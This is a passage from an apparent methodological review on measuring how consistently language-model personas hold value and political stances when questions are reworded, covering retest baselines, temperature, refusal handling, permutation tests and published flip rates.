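If a persona supports a policy with probability 0.9 under every wording, its answers to two wordings will still sometimes differ by chance. The chance of a yes followed by a no is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, and the reverse order is equally likely, so two independent answers disagree 18% of the time. For any probability p of support, the disagreement rate is 2p(1 − p), which is 2% at 0.99, 32% at 0.8 and 50% at 0.5.

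This is the retest rate, and any flip rate from sampled answers includes it. If the flip rate under rewording is 25% and the retest rate is 18%, the excess flip rate is 7 points, and only that excess is evidence about wording. A tester who samples one answer per wording can't make this subtraction. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that such a design attributes the model's randomness to the prompt, and so may overestimate how much prompts matter. *DEPART* (2026), a study of models across languages, has the same limitation in its statistics, because with one observation per combination, an effect specific to that combination can't be distinguished from noise.

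The tester has to retest the rewordings as well as the original. Suppose a persona supports a position with probability 0.9 under the original wording and 0.7 under a rewording. Its answers to the two wordings will disagree 34% of the time. Subtracting the original's retest disagreement rate of 18% leaves 16 points. But the rewording has a retest disagreement rate of 42%, so the average of the two rates is 30%, and subtracting that leaves only 4 points. The other 12 points arise because the persona's answers vary more under the rewording, even when the same wording is repeated.

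With this averaged baseline, the excess flip rate always equals the square of the shift in probability. Here the shift is 0.2, so the excess is 0.04, or 4 points. A small excess can therefore come from a large shift. An excess of 7 points could mean that every persona shifts by about 26 percentage points between wordings, or that 7 personas in 100 go from certain support to certain opposition while the other 93 don't move. A tester should look at the individual personas to see which it is.

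Another consequence is that the true excess can't be negative, and is zero only if the wordings produce exactly the same probabilities. *JudgeSense* (2026), which reworded the instructions given to models that grade other models' output, therefore notes that a hypothesis of exactly zero effect is false before anyone collects data. A significance test will always reject that hypothesis given enough answers, so what matters is the size of the excess.

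Few papers report retest rates for value-laden decisions, but *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* does. Its models changed 3% of decisions when the researchers re-ran the original clinical cases and fewer than 9% when they paraphrased them, a difference of less than 6 percentage points. Some of that difference could still be chance, because the 3% comes only from the original cases, and answers to the paraphrased ones may vary more between runs.

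When a tester changes something meaningful in a prompt, such as the persona's stated values, the resulting change in the answer should be compared with the change produced by a harmless paraphrase, rather than with the variation from asking the identical question again. *Compared to What?* (2026) studies experiments in which a researcher alters one chosen feature of a prompt. Of 14 effects that stood out against repeated sampling, 12 no longer did when the baseline was a paraphrase. The two tests also used different statistics, and the paper doesn't separate the effect of changing the statistics from the effect of changing the baseline.

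### Temperature and the likeliest answer

Temperature controls how random a model's sampling is. At a temperature of 1, the model draws answers in proportion to their probabilities. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between probabilities, and higher ones flatten them. Changing the temperature can therefore change the retest rate even when the persona's values and the question stay the same. For the persona with 0.9 support, a temperature of 0.5 raises support to about 0.99 and cuts the retest rate from 18% to about 2%. A temperature of 2 lowers support to 0.75 and raises the retest rate to nearly 38%.

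At temperature 0, the model takes the likeliest option every time, at least in principle. The retest rate is then close to zero, and every flip seems to come from the wording. This looks like a clean solution, but it changes what the test measures. Compare two personas whose support drops by 20 points when the tester rewords the question:

| Persona's support under two wordings | Flip rate, likeliest answer | Flip rate, sampled answers | Retest rate, sampled answers | Excess, sampled answers |
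|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, then 40% | 100% | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| 95%, then 75% | 0% | 27.5% | 23.5% | 4 points |

Taking the most likely answer completely separates the two personas, even though the rewording moved them equally far. Sampling treats them alike, but its noise nearly hides the effect. *JudgeSense* found this problem in practice, with uncontrolled sampling making its models look less sensitive to wording than they were. So a low excess of stance changes over chance is weak evidence of robustness when the setup is noisy.

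It is sensible to test the persona in the setting where people will use it. An assistant that gives advice at temperature 1 should be tested at temperature 1, since its users will get sampled answers. If the model's option probabilities are available, the tester can calculate every column of the table from one reading per wording, without repeated runs.

Closed models often don't allow this. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) had to run GPT-5-mini at the provider's fixed temperature of 1. It ran Gemini at temperature 0 and left it out of the repeated runs, so the retest results cover only GPT-5-mini. Temperature 0 may not remove all variation, so it's better to check. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), another study of models as graders, did so by running each comparison ten times at temperature 0.

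When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its final yes depends on the reasoning it happened to write. Reading that probability once no longer captures the randomness, so the tester has to repeat the whole run. Bang and colleagues and Helm and Priebe turned off reasoning in their Qwen models, so their retest results may not hold for the same models with reasoning on.

Some researchers take a majority vote over several answers; *Compared to What?* uses three. Voting over three answers lowers the 0.9 persona's retest rate from 18% to about 5%. This is fine if answers will also be chosen by majority vote in actual use, but the resulting flip rate isn't comparable with one from single answers.

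### Scales, refusals and free text

On a rating scale, a tester can count any movement or only movement across the midpoint. Counting any movement is too sensitive for stances, since a persona that goes from 8 to 9 on a ten-point scale hasn't changed sides. Counting only crossings misses large moves on one side, as with the euthanasia item. Bang and colleagues count crossings. In their human benchmark, people who answered the same seven-point questions twice, ten days apart, crossed the midpoint in 8.1% of cases, so zero crossings is the wrong target. Some of these people had presumably changed their minds.

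Seven-point scales also have a middle answer, so the tester must decide in advance whether going from 5 to 4 is a flip. The tester can avoid this problem by treating 4 as neutral and reporting moves to neutral separately from full reversals. Reporting the average movement in scale points both with and without the sign of each move also helps. If half the personas move up two points and half move down two, the average is zero with signs and two without. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports both averages for nine models that took psychological questionnaires under two prompts.

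How a tester counts refusals can change a flip rate more than the choice of formula does. If 75 of 100 comparisons keep their stance, 10 reverse it and 15 go from a stance to a refusal, the flip rate is 12% when the tester drops the refusals, 25% when refusals count as flips and 10% when they count as no change. A neutral answer is a stance because it states the persona's position, but a refusal doesn't state one and may come from the model's safety training and have nothing to do with the persona. The cleanest solution is to give refusals their own rate and their own retest baseline. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* does the first part by separately measuring how much the prompt changes the share of missing answers.

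Researchers often prevent refusals or discard them. Helm and Priebe kept only answers that began with "Yes" or "No". Jin and colleagues wrote the opening of the model's answer, a sentence saying which group the self-driving car should save. This produces a stance for most questions, including some where the model would otherwise have given none. It may not always be necessary. When *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the two treatments. Moore and colleagues added an "I don't know" option and found no significant change in consistency, though the third option raises the maximum of their measure, so the two sets of scores need rescaling before comparison.

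If the persona answers in free text, researchers usually have a second model label which side the text takes. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, the second model's labels matched a human reviewer's on all 50 responses in a sample. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, which is twice the study's retest rate. The stances in Moore and colleagues' open-ended test were harder to classify because the models wrote arguments without committing to a recommendation. Three judge models labelled them with a median kappa of about 0.7.

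A judge that errs at random on 5% of texts makes a perfectly steady persona appear to flip 9.5% of the time. The retest answers go through the same judge, so the subtraction removes most of this error, but it doesn't remove errors that depend on the wording. If the judge reads the reworded question next to the answer, the rewording can affect the judge's label as well as the persona's answer. The tester can prevent this by always showing the judge the same version of the question. It's also worth having the judge label some texts twice, since one judge in *JudgeSense* gave conflicting answers to more than a fifth of identical prompts.

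### Averages and slants that personas share

If a researcher only wants to know how much support a policy gets, averaging over wordings is the right approach. The average has error from the choice of wordings, which shrinks as the number of wordings grows, and error from random sampling, which shrinks as the total number of answers grows. Asking one wording a thousand times makes the sampling error small but does not reduce the error from the choice of wording.

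Average support across wordings doesn't show how often personas change their stance. In one simulated population, 80% of personas support a policy under all five wordings and 20% under none. In another, every persona supports it under four wordings and opposes it under the fifth. Average support is 80% in both. *Same Question, Different Answers* addresses this problem for factual questions by reporting three scores: how often a model is right under every wording, on average, and under at least one. The same approach works for stances. Support in the first population is 80% on all three scores, while in the second it is 0%, 80% and 100%.

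Averages also cause problems when a researcher compares two of them, for instance to find out whether personas support one policy more than another. Helm and Priebe analysed this problem with their simulated shoppers. Their example is about buying shoes, but the statistics apply to any yes/no question.

Their model of an answer has three levels. At the persona level, each persona has its own underlying probability of saying yes. At the wording level, each wording shifts that probability up or down. They measure the shift in log-odds, a scale on which the same push matters more in the middle than at the ends: a shift of 1 takes a persona from 50% to 73%, but from 90% only to 96%. At the repeat level, the model draws each individual answer at random from the shifted probability. In symbols, for persona i and wording j:

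log-odds of yes = persona i's usual log-odds + u(j) + e(i, j)

The term u(j) is the part of the shift that all personas share, and e(i, j) is the part specific to one persona. ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in shifts that comes from u(j). It ranges from 0, where each persona reacts to a wording in its own way, to 1, where a wording shifts every persona's answer by the same amount. Helm and Priebe estimated values between 0.09 and 0.48 for nine models from the Mistral and Qwen families. They couldn't estimate ρ for the tenth model because it always said yes.

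The shared part of the wording effect makes the usual tests unreliable. A sign test subtracts each persona's average for the second message from its average for the first, and counts how many personas lean each way. With 50 personas and no real preference, the count should look like 50 coin tosses, so 33 or more leaning the same way counts as a significant difference. But if the wordings of the first message happen to be slightly more inviting, most personas lean towards it together, and the 50 personas provide only about as much evidence as a few independent ones.

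That is how false alarms could exceed 80%, instead of the intended 5%, in Helm and Priebe's worst settings. The results by model are a little milder. With 50 personas, the false alarm rate was between 31% and 72% for the nine models that didn't always say yes. With ten personas, it never exceeded 32%. (As printed, the equations give both messages the same u(j), which would largely cancel when one subtracts them. In the experiment each side had its own wordings, and so its own shifts.)

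The estimated wording effects probably include some changes of meaning. The wordings that were supposed to mean the same thing include "a pair of running shoes", "some stylish sneakers" and "some comfortable athletic shoes", and a persona could reasonably want one of those and not another.

Helm and Priebe's solution is a permutation test that treats the wordings, and not the personas, as the independent pieces of evidence. It works as follows:

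1. For each wording, average the difference between the two messages over all personas.
2. Average those differences to get one overall result.
3. Randomly flip the sign of each wording's difference, as if the two messages had swapped labels, and recompute the overall result.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these results at least as far from zero as the real one.

If the two messages are equivalent, swapping their labels makes no difference on average, so the real result shouldn't stand out from the results with swapped labels. In the sneaker data, the test's false alarm rate stayed between 1% and 8% for the same nine models.

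The test needs many wordings. With 50 personas, Helm and Priebe compared 20 wordings asked 5 times each with 5 wordings asked 20 times each, so both designs collected 100 answers per persona and message. The chance of detecting a preference between sneakers and boots was 100% with 20 wordings and 49% with 5 for Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model, and 90% and 29% for Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model. For the Mistral model, 5 wordings asked only 5 times each did just as well as 5 asked 20 times each, so the extra 15 repeats did not improve detection. Both 100-answer designs have the same sampling error, but the one with 20 wordings has a quarter of the wording variance.

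Five wordings are also too few for an exact sign-flip test to reach significance at the 5% level. There are only 32 ways to flip five signs, and two of them always give a result as extreme as the real one, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or 6.25%. Helm and Priebe draw sign flips at random, which is presumably how some of their five-wording tests got below 5%. An exact test needs at least six wordings, and ten give a comfortable margin.

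The permutation test shows whether two averages differ by more than the choice of wordings would explain. It doesn't measure how often personas flip. A tester can still use it in a study of flips, for example to check whether a strongly worded value profile changes average support for a policy. The two profiles being compared should get the same wordings, so that most of any shift common to both cancels out.

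### A minimal design

No study has worked out the ideal size for a rewording test of values, so the numbers below are a judgement based on the arithmetic above.

| Part | Minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 40 | If flip rates vary between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average is accurate to about ±5 points |
| Personas | 20, plus a run without a persona | Personas share many wording effects, so extra ones add less than extra wordings |
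| Wordings per question | 10, including the original | Six is the least that a permutation test on a single question can use |
| Repeats per wording | 5 | Two are enough for an average retest rate; five help to identify personas that are close to a tie |

That makes 40,000 persona answers and 2,000 without a persona, which is modest compared with the 150,000 one-word answers Helm and Priebe collected from each model. Where option probabilities are available and the model answers without reasoning first, one reading of those probabilities can replace the five repeats, reducing the total to 8,400. The hard part is writing ten wordings that keep the meaning. If a question has only six good wordings, it is better to use those six than to add doubtful ones.

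The personas should include some whose values favour each side of a question and some whose values conflict. Each answer should come from a new conversation, because a model that sees two wordings of a question together can make its answers match. Repeats and rewordings should run in random order over the same period. Otherwise, the effect of a model update partway through could look like an effect of wording.

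The main result to report is the pairwise flip rate, followed by the retest rate and the excess of the first over the second, each with a confidence interval. Answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, so 40,000 answers provide much less evidence than 40,000 independent ones would. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends standard errors that account for this grouping. A simple alternative is to resample whole questions, with all their answers, and recompute the rates each time.

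The direction of the flips is also worth reporting. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* criticises single flip rates because they count a model correcting itself and a model caving in as the same thing. For personas, the useful distinction is between flips towards the model's default stance and flips away from it. If most flips are towards the default, the persona probably has less influence under some wordings, whereas an even mix looks more like general instability.

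Readers also need the model version, the temperature, how the tester turned answers into stances, and the refusal rate under each wording. They need results for individual questions too, because an average excess of 5 points could come from very large excesses on just two of 40 questions. With the raw answers and the full list of wordings, anyone who prefers kappa or a divergence measure can calculate it.

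## Rates reported when no persona is given

A persona's flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same model changes sides when it has no persona. If answers flip on 10% of comparisons with a persona, the persona has made the model more consistent if its default rate is 20%, but less consistent if that rate is 2%. Published rates without a persona range from barely above chance to more than half of all questions. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers reworded and how they counted flips, so rates from two studies are rarely comparable.

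### The 2024 dispute

In 2023, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* reported that models reacted to changes in survey questions that don't significantly affect people's answers. The next year, three groups tested rewording on political and moral questions and reached different conclusions.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) drew the most pessimistic conclusions, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They changed only the lead-in to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, for instance from "What is your opinion on the following proposition" to "What is your view on the following proposition". The wording of the propositions stayed the same, so this is closer to prompt rewording than to question rewording. Across ten lead-ins, Mistral 7B contradicted itself on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when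 asked for its thoughts, and disagreed when asked for its view. The temperature was 0, so chance should explain little of this variation.

Mistral stayed on the same side of 48 propositions whatever the lead-in, and all the flips occurred in the rest. Even so, switching between two lead-ins moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0, where lower means further left, and also changed its social score. This shift was larger than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions on the test's website in 2020.

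Mistral's answers flipped on 14 propositions (23% of the test) and GPT-3.5's on 23 (37%), but these are any-flip scores, which count a proposition if even one of the ten wordings changes the answer. For a proposition that flips, 20% of the pairs of wordings disagree if one wording gives a different answer from the other nine, and 56% disagree if the answers split 5–5. The pairwise flip rate over the whole test must therefore lie between about 5% and 13% for Mistral and between about 7% and 21% for GPT-3.5.

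The two models were also selected for the rewording test because they complied most when told to pick an option. Without that instruction, this version of GPT-3.5 gave a valid answer to only one of the 62 propositions, so Röttger and colleagues added that the model had to choose "or I will lose my job". Both versions of GPT-4 gave hardly any valid answers even then, so the strongest models were not tested on rewording.

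Ceron and colleagues compared answers to each policy statement with answers to paraphrases, a negated version and a version with the opposite meaning, sampling 30 answers to each prompt. For comparison, six students answered 50 of the statements and their variants. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement between two sets of answers. A consistent respondent scores 1 on paraphrases and close to −1 on negations and opposites, where the answer should reverse.

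| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite | Same stance under six instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 57% |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 | 67% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 83% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 | 75% |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 | not tested |

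The last column covers all 239 statements and a different change, in which the statement stayed fixed and the instruction around it varied.

Llama 2 70B was as consistent across paraphrases as the students. Its kappa of 0.90 corresponds to a flip rate of at most roughly 5%, while Llama 2 7B's kappa of 0.52 corresponds to at most about 24%. Many of the smaller models' flips probably occurred on statements where their answers were almost evenly split. When given an identical prompt 30 times, Llama 2 70B clearly favored one side on more than 80% of statements, but Mistral 7B and Flan-T5 did so on only about 40%.

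Negation was much harder for every model. If yes and no are equally common, the students' −0.69 means that they reversed their answer about 85% of the time, so even people sometimes fail to reverse it. Llama 2 70B's −0.36 means that it reversed its answer about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pooling paraphrases and negations into one flip rate would have made this model look far less consistent than the students, although the two were equally consistent on paraphrases.

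Moore and colleagues reached the most favourable conclusion. They reworded whole questions from ValueConsistency, a dataset they generated with GPT-4, and scored the average divergence between a model's answers. They report that this score can reach at most 0.46 when there are two stances. On US topics in English, models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent across paraphrases as 81 people who answered the same ones. Chat models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving or national parks.

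The most striking figures in that paper compare answers to different questions about one topic, not paraphrases of one question. Llama 3 70B scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, near the ceiling, and 0 on women's rights. The same kind of comparison found Llama 3 more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. On related questions, people averaged 0.29 and Llama 3 averaged 0.19. Both comparisons with people somewhat favor the models, because the researchers had probabilities only for the models.

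### Why the 2024 results differ

Model size explains a good part of the disagreement. Röttger and colleagues tested rewording on a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-3.5, while Moore and colleagues got their favourable result with models of 34 billion parameters or more. Within the Llama 2 family, Ceron and colleagues found that kappa on paraphrases rose from 0.52 at 7 billion parameters to 0.89 at 70 billion.

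The items differ as well. The Political Compass Test includes maxims such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" and "all authority should be questioned". Most people would want to answer "it depends" to these, but the test has no neutral option, so near-ties between agreeing and disagreeing are likely. Voting advice statements propose particular policies, which gives a model more information to base its answer on.

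Which model is steadier also depends on which part of the prompt changes. Under the ten lead-ins, Mistral 7B had 14 contradictions and GPT-3.5 had 23. But under the six instructions of Ceron and colleagues, Mistral kept its stance on only 57% of statements, against 83% for GPT-3.5. Both tests varied the text around a fixed statement, but the six instructions also changed the answer words, for instance from "agree" and "disagree" to "favorable" and "detrimental". Mistral may be more sensitive to those words.

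The same data can look consistent or inconsistent depending on the measure. *The Generation Gap* (2024) tested models on 249 World Values Survey questions, using eight versions of the prompt. The answers were inconsistent on 56.3% of the questions, but on 95.5% of them, more than half of the answers fell on a single option or the options next to it. Neither figure is a flip rate, since moving one step along a scale often leaves the stance unchanged.

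Moore and colleagues found that base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, were generally more consistent than the chat models built on them, although Llama 3 was an exception on paraphrases. Ceron and colleagues also tried base models but dropped them because they gave no reliable answers. These findings can both be right, because a model that gives yes and no about equal probability for every question has a divergence near zero, so it scores as almost perfectly consistent without favoring either answer.

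The groups' free-text results also differ. Röttger and colleagues found that Mistral gave contradictory answers on 10 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 13, slightly fewer than with multiple choice. However, both models tended to disagree with everything in free text, which leaves less room for flips. Moore and colleagues found most models somewhat less consistent in free text than with multiple choice. The most likely reason for the difference is that Röttger's group told the models to take a clear stance, whereas Moore's group had them write arguments and used a judge model to classify which side each argument took.

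### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work covers stronger models and has better controls, but it hasn't produced a single agreed rate. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on World Values Survey questions in more than 167,000 simulated interviews. It applied ten kinds of change, some to the question and some to the answer options. Larger models were generally more robust, but paraphrasing and combinations of changes still affected all nine. All nine also favoured whichever option came last, so a test that reorders the options while rewording the question would count some of that bias as sensitivity to wording.

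The steadiest models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* tested on 50 clinical dilemmas. The researchers reworded only the value-laden phrases in each case, ran every version ten times at temperature 1 and measured how often a run departed from the model's majority decision on the original case. This flip rate averaged below 9% for reworded cases, which was not significantly different from the 3% rate when the original wording was repeated (p = 0.58).

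The p-value of 0.58 is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. The Mann–Whitney U test ranks all the flip rates and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. If most cases never flip in either condition, most of the ranks are tied, and a few cases that flip often will raise the average without changing the test result much. A small excess of flips concentrated in a few cases is therefore quite possible, and would fit a gap of several points between the averages despite the high p-value.

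The prompt contained no value profile, but it still gave the model a partial persona by describing it as an experienced physician advising a patient. That role may have made the answers more consistent, but checking this would require a run that omits it.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, wrote ten moral scenarios in two wordings each and gave them to five models, with reasoning switched on and off. Every model reached the same verdict on both wordings for nine or ten of the ten scenarios. Ten pairs give only a rough estimate, since even a model that matched on all ten could have a true flip rate of about 26%. Madur puts the uncertainty at roughly 20 percentage points either way.

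The few flips that did occur are also hard to attribute to the wording. In the same experiment, Madur posed each of 100 scenarios three times without changing anything, and the verdict varied on up to seven of them, depending on the model and mode. One flipped pair in ten could easily result from the same random variation.

Small open models appear much less consistent in the framing experiments of Hwang and colleagues, who measured how often the majority of ten sampled answers changed between the original and one rewritten version. Averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, plain paraphrases of the scenario changed 20% of decisions, and value-laden retellings changed 41%. Describing one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant changed 30%, compared with 20% for paraphrases of the options. More vivid language changed 13%, slightly less than the 15% for its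 paraphrase baseline.

So two of the three kinds of framing had an effect beyond that of rewording alone. But the framed rates are closer to a worst case than to a typical one, because Hwang and colleagues wrote each frame to favour the option the model had originally rejected. The 20% for plain paraphrase is the relevant baseline for a persona test on models of this size. It probably overstates the effect of wording a little, since the majority among ten answers can change by chance when the model is close to a tie. This matters most for Llama, whose flips under paraphrase were mostly near-ties.

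Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) also used the Political Compass Test in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Unlike the 2024 test, theirs reworded the propositions by machine-translating them into German and back, which changed 53 of the 62 English items. They asked each item four times at temperature 0.5. With the reworded items, the English economic scores of four of the five models moved to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points. The original scores ranged from −6.3 to −4.9 on a scale from −10 to 10, so even the largest shift would have kept any of the models on the economic left.

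Levy Yeyati and colleagues collected the answers to the two versions in separate sessions, so they don't treat the shifts as effects of wording alone. Translating the propositions into German and back may also have changed what some of them mean. A shift in score also differs from a flip rate, because it can come from many answers moving from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" without changing sides.

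Their item-level results appear much more stable. The average answers to the original and reworded English items had a correlation of 0.92 across the five models. But a shift that most answers share doesn't affect the correlation, so it can stay high while the total score shifts. The shift in the total matters more when such scores are used to compare groups. GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English with the official wordings, but the difference was practically zero with reworded versions in both languages.

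### Which items and models flip most

Contrary to the usual assumption, a question can divide people without being a near-tie for a model. Moore and colleagues did find that chat models waver on questions that divide people. But in 24 of the 50 clinical dilemmas, no more than 70% of the 25 physicians chose the same recommendation, while most of the 12 models in the main experiment each gave the same recommendation nearly every time. How much a model varied between identical runs had almost no relation to how much the physicians disagreed, with an average correlation of −0.005. These runs repeated the questions without rewording them.

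The paraphrase rates of Hwang and colleagues point the same way. These are the shares of decisions that changed when they paraphrased the scenario without adding a frame:

| Type of case | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| Conflicts between social roles | 17% | 29% | 28% |
| US Supreme Court cases | 19% | 25% | 20% |
| Medical triage | 26% | 28% | 34% |

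Answers to moral dilemmas flipped least in all three models. Answers to triage cases flipped most in two models and nearly the most in the third, but those percentages appear to come from only about 50 cases. The ranking also isn't fixed. When the researchers paraphrased the options, Mistral's triage rate dropped to 13% or less, while its rate for role conflicts stayed above 20%.

How evenly a model divides its probability between the options is a better guide to which answers will flip than how controversial the question is among people. Researchers can measure this before any rewording, at least for open models, and it would explain why flips cluster in a minority of propositions. The explanation is incomplete, because most of Mistral's and Qwen's flips under paraphrase came with large shifts in probability.

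GPT-3.5 does badly in nearly every test that includes it. It had the most contradictions in the 2024 test, and in 2026 its answers to the original and reworded English propositions had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for the four other models. The open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters also do badly. So many of the published rates come from GPT-3.5 and models of that size that the literature probably makes current models look less consistent than they are.

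Beyond that, a model's size doesn't reliably predict how stable its answers are. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, gave five models 200 opinion questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases, and allowed only "yes", "no" or "neither" as answers. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were among the more sensitive, even though Llama 3 70B belongs to the group of large models that looked as steady as people in 2024.

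Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that alignment and reasoning design matter more than size alone, but their five models differ in all of these respects, so comparing them can't settle the question. Switching reasoning on and off within one model is a cleaner comparison. In Madur's data, 2 of 50 pairs across the five models flipped without reasoning and 4 of 50 flipped with it. These numbers are too small to show that reasoning does harm, but they give no reason to assume that a reasoning model needs less testing.

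Default stances also change between versions of a model. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's majority recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's on 6 of the 50 original clinical cases, with identical prompts. A tester who compares a persona on a new model with a published no-persona rate for an older one may therefore mistake a difference between versions for an effect of the persona. Running the same questions without a persona on the new model avoids this.

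## Rates reported when the model answers as a persona

Much less is known about how rewording affects models with a persona than models without one. Six studies are closely related, but none reports the share of personas that change sides when a researcher rewords a question. They report how well a persona's answers correlate across two wordings, how far the average persona moves on a political map, or how closely simulated answers match real ones. Most also reworded the instruction or the persona, not the survey questions.

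Bang and colleagues ran the clearest test of question rewording as a check on a new kind of persona. The results are hard to interpret without knowing how those personas work and what the researchers did to the answers afterwards.

### Latent-Predisposition Personas

An ordinary demographic persona gives the model a respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Bang and colleagues found that a population of such personas is more ideological than real respondents are. The personas' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real respondents' opinions, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers.

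Bang and colleagues tested several existing remedies as baselines. One adds an instruction that real people often hold mixed views. Others add a backstory, either a first-person version of the profile or a short life story that the model writes. In Anthology, the model invents 400 life stories and the researchers match them to survey respondents by demographics. The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature. On Qwen, these methods mostly lowered the correlations by making each persona answer more randomly, so the simulated people looked less ideological partly because they kept contradicting themselves.

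Latent-Predisposition Personas differ from one another in ways that stay fixed. Each one starts with the demographic profile and gets three additions:

- A level of political engagement, which is high for 25% of personas, middling for 35% and low for 40%.
- A value profile covering tradition, self-direction, security, benevolence, achievement and universalism.
- A position on each issue relative to people with similar politics, such as "noticeably more liberal" on regulating banks.

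Whether a persona is given its own issue positions depends on its political engagement. Highly engaged personas get none and follow their party, in line with an old finding in political science that ideologically consistent views are found mostly among people who follow politics closely. Personas with low engagement differ from their party on about four issues in five. One example is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics, is somewhat conservative on climate for a Democrat and is noticeably conservative on taxes.

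All three additions are chosen at random, regardless of how the real respondent answered, so the value profile doesn't describe the person whose age and party the persona shares. The method aims for a realistic population. Its reliability figures show whether an invented person answers consistently, but they don't show whether that person resembles any particular real one.

### Reliability and sharpening

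To compare personas with people, Bang and colleagues treat their reliability measure as the correlation between a persona's answers to the same question on two occasions. They divide it by the same correlation for the people who answered their 14 political questions twice. A ratio of 1 means that the personas are as steady as those people, whose correlation was between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on how partisan they were. The ratio can therefore exceed 1, which isn't necessarily good, since real opinions change.

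When a question was repeated word for word, the baseline personas on Qwen changed sides in 14.9–18.1% of cases. The new personas did so in 7.4% of cases on Qwen and 0.4% on Gemma, compared with 8.1% for people. These are retest rates, so they don't measure the effect of rewording.

Most of the new personas' steadiness on Qwen comes from sharpening, a step applied after the model produces its probabilities. Sharpening raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1, which is the same as lowering the temperature to τ. At the τ = 0.15 that Bang and colleagues used, a persona's 60% chance of supporting a policy becomes 94%. Without sharpening, the new personas' reliability on Qwen fell from 0.95 to 0.54, roughly the baselines' level. Removing the value profile didn't reduce reliability (1.02 without the values, 0.95 with them).

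Sharpening can make a persona much steadier when the tester repeats a question but much less steady when the tester rewords it. In the earlier example, the persona's support fell from 60% to 40% under a new wording. After sharpening, it falls from 94% to 6%. The retest rate drops from 48% to 12%, but the flip rate rises from 52% to 88%, so the excess grows from 4 points to 76.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) recalculated the political scores of persona-prompted models at temperatures from 0 to 2. In the four largest models, total variability stayed roughly the same across temperatures. At low temperatures, less of it came from randomness in the answers and more from the prompt, especially in the Qwen models. A persona's answers may therefore look stable when the same prompt is repeated at temperature 0 but still vary when the prompt changes.

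Sharpening also makes the baselines less realistic. Bang and colleagues measure realism by correlation error, the distance between the correlations among simulated answers and those among real ones. Two samples of real people have an error of 1.10. On Qwen, the baselines had errors of 1.46–1.87 at the settings that best balanced realism and reliability. When the researchers sharpened them to roughly human reliability, the errors rose to 2.24–2.54 because members of each party converged on the same pattern of answers. The new personas withstood sharpening because they already differed from one another, and had an error of 1.68 at a reliability of 0.95.

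So a researcher can make almost any persona steady, and a reliability figure means little without the realism that it cost.

### What happened when the questions changed

For the rewording check, Bang and colleagues wrote a second version of each of the 14 questions, with the same meaning and answer scale. They kept each persona's text and random draws the same, then correlated its answers to the two versions. The second versions are in their code release but not in the paper, so readers of the paper alone can't judge how equivalent they are to the originals.

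| Personas | Identical wording, chosen setting | Reworded, chosen setting | Reworded, highest reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| New personas, Qwen | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Baselines, Qwen | 0.33–0.59 | 0.32–0.44 | 0.37–0.86 |
| New personas, Gemma | 1.24 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Baselines, Gemma | 0.61–0.98 | 0.37–0.89 | 0.37–0.91 |

All figures are ratios to the human retest correlation. Every type of persona lost reliability when the questions changed, and the new personas kept the most reliability on both models.

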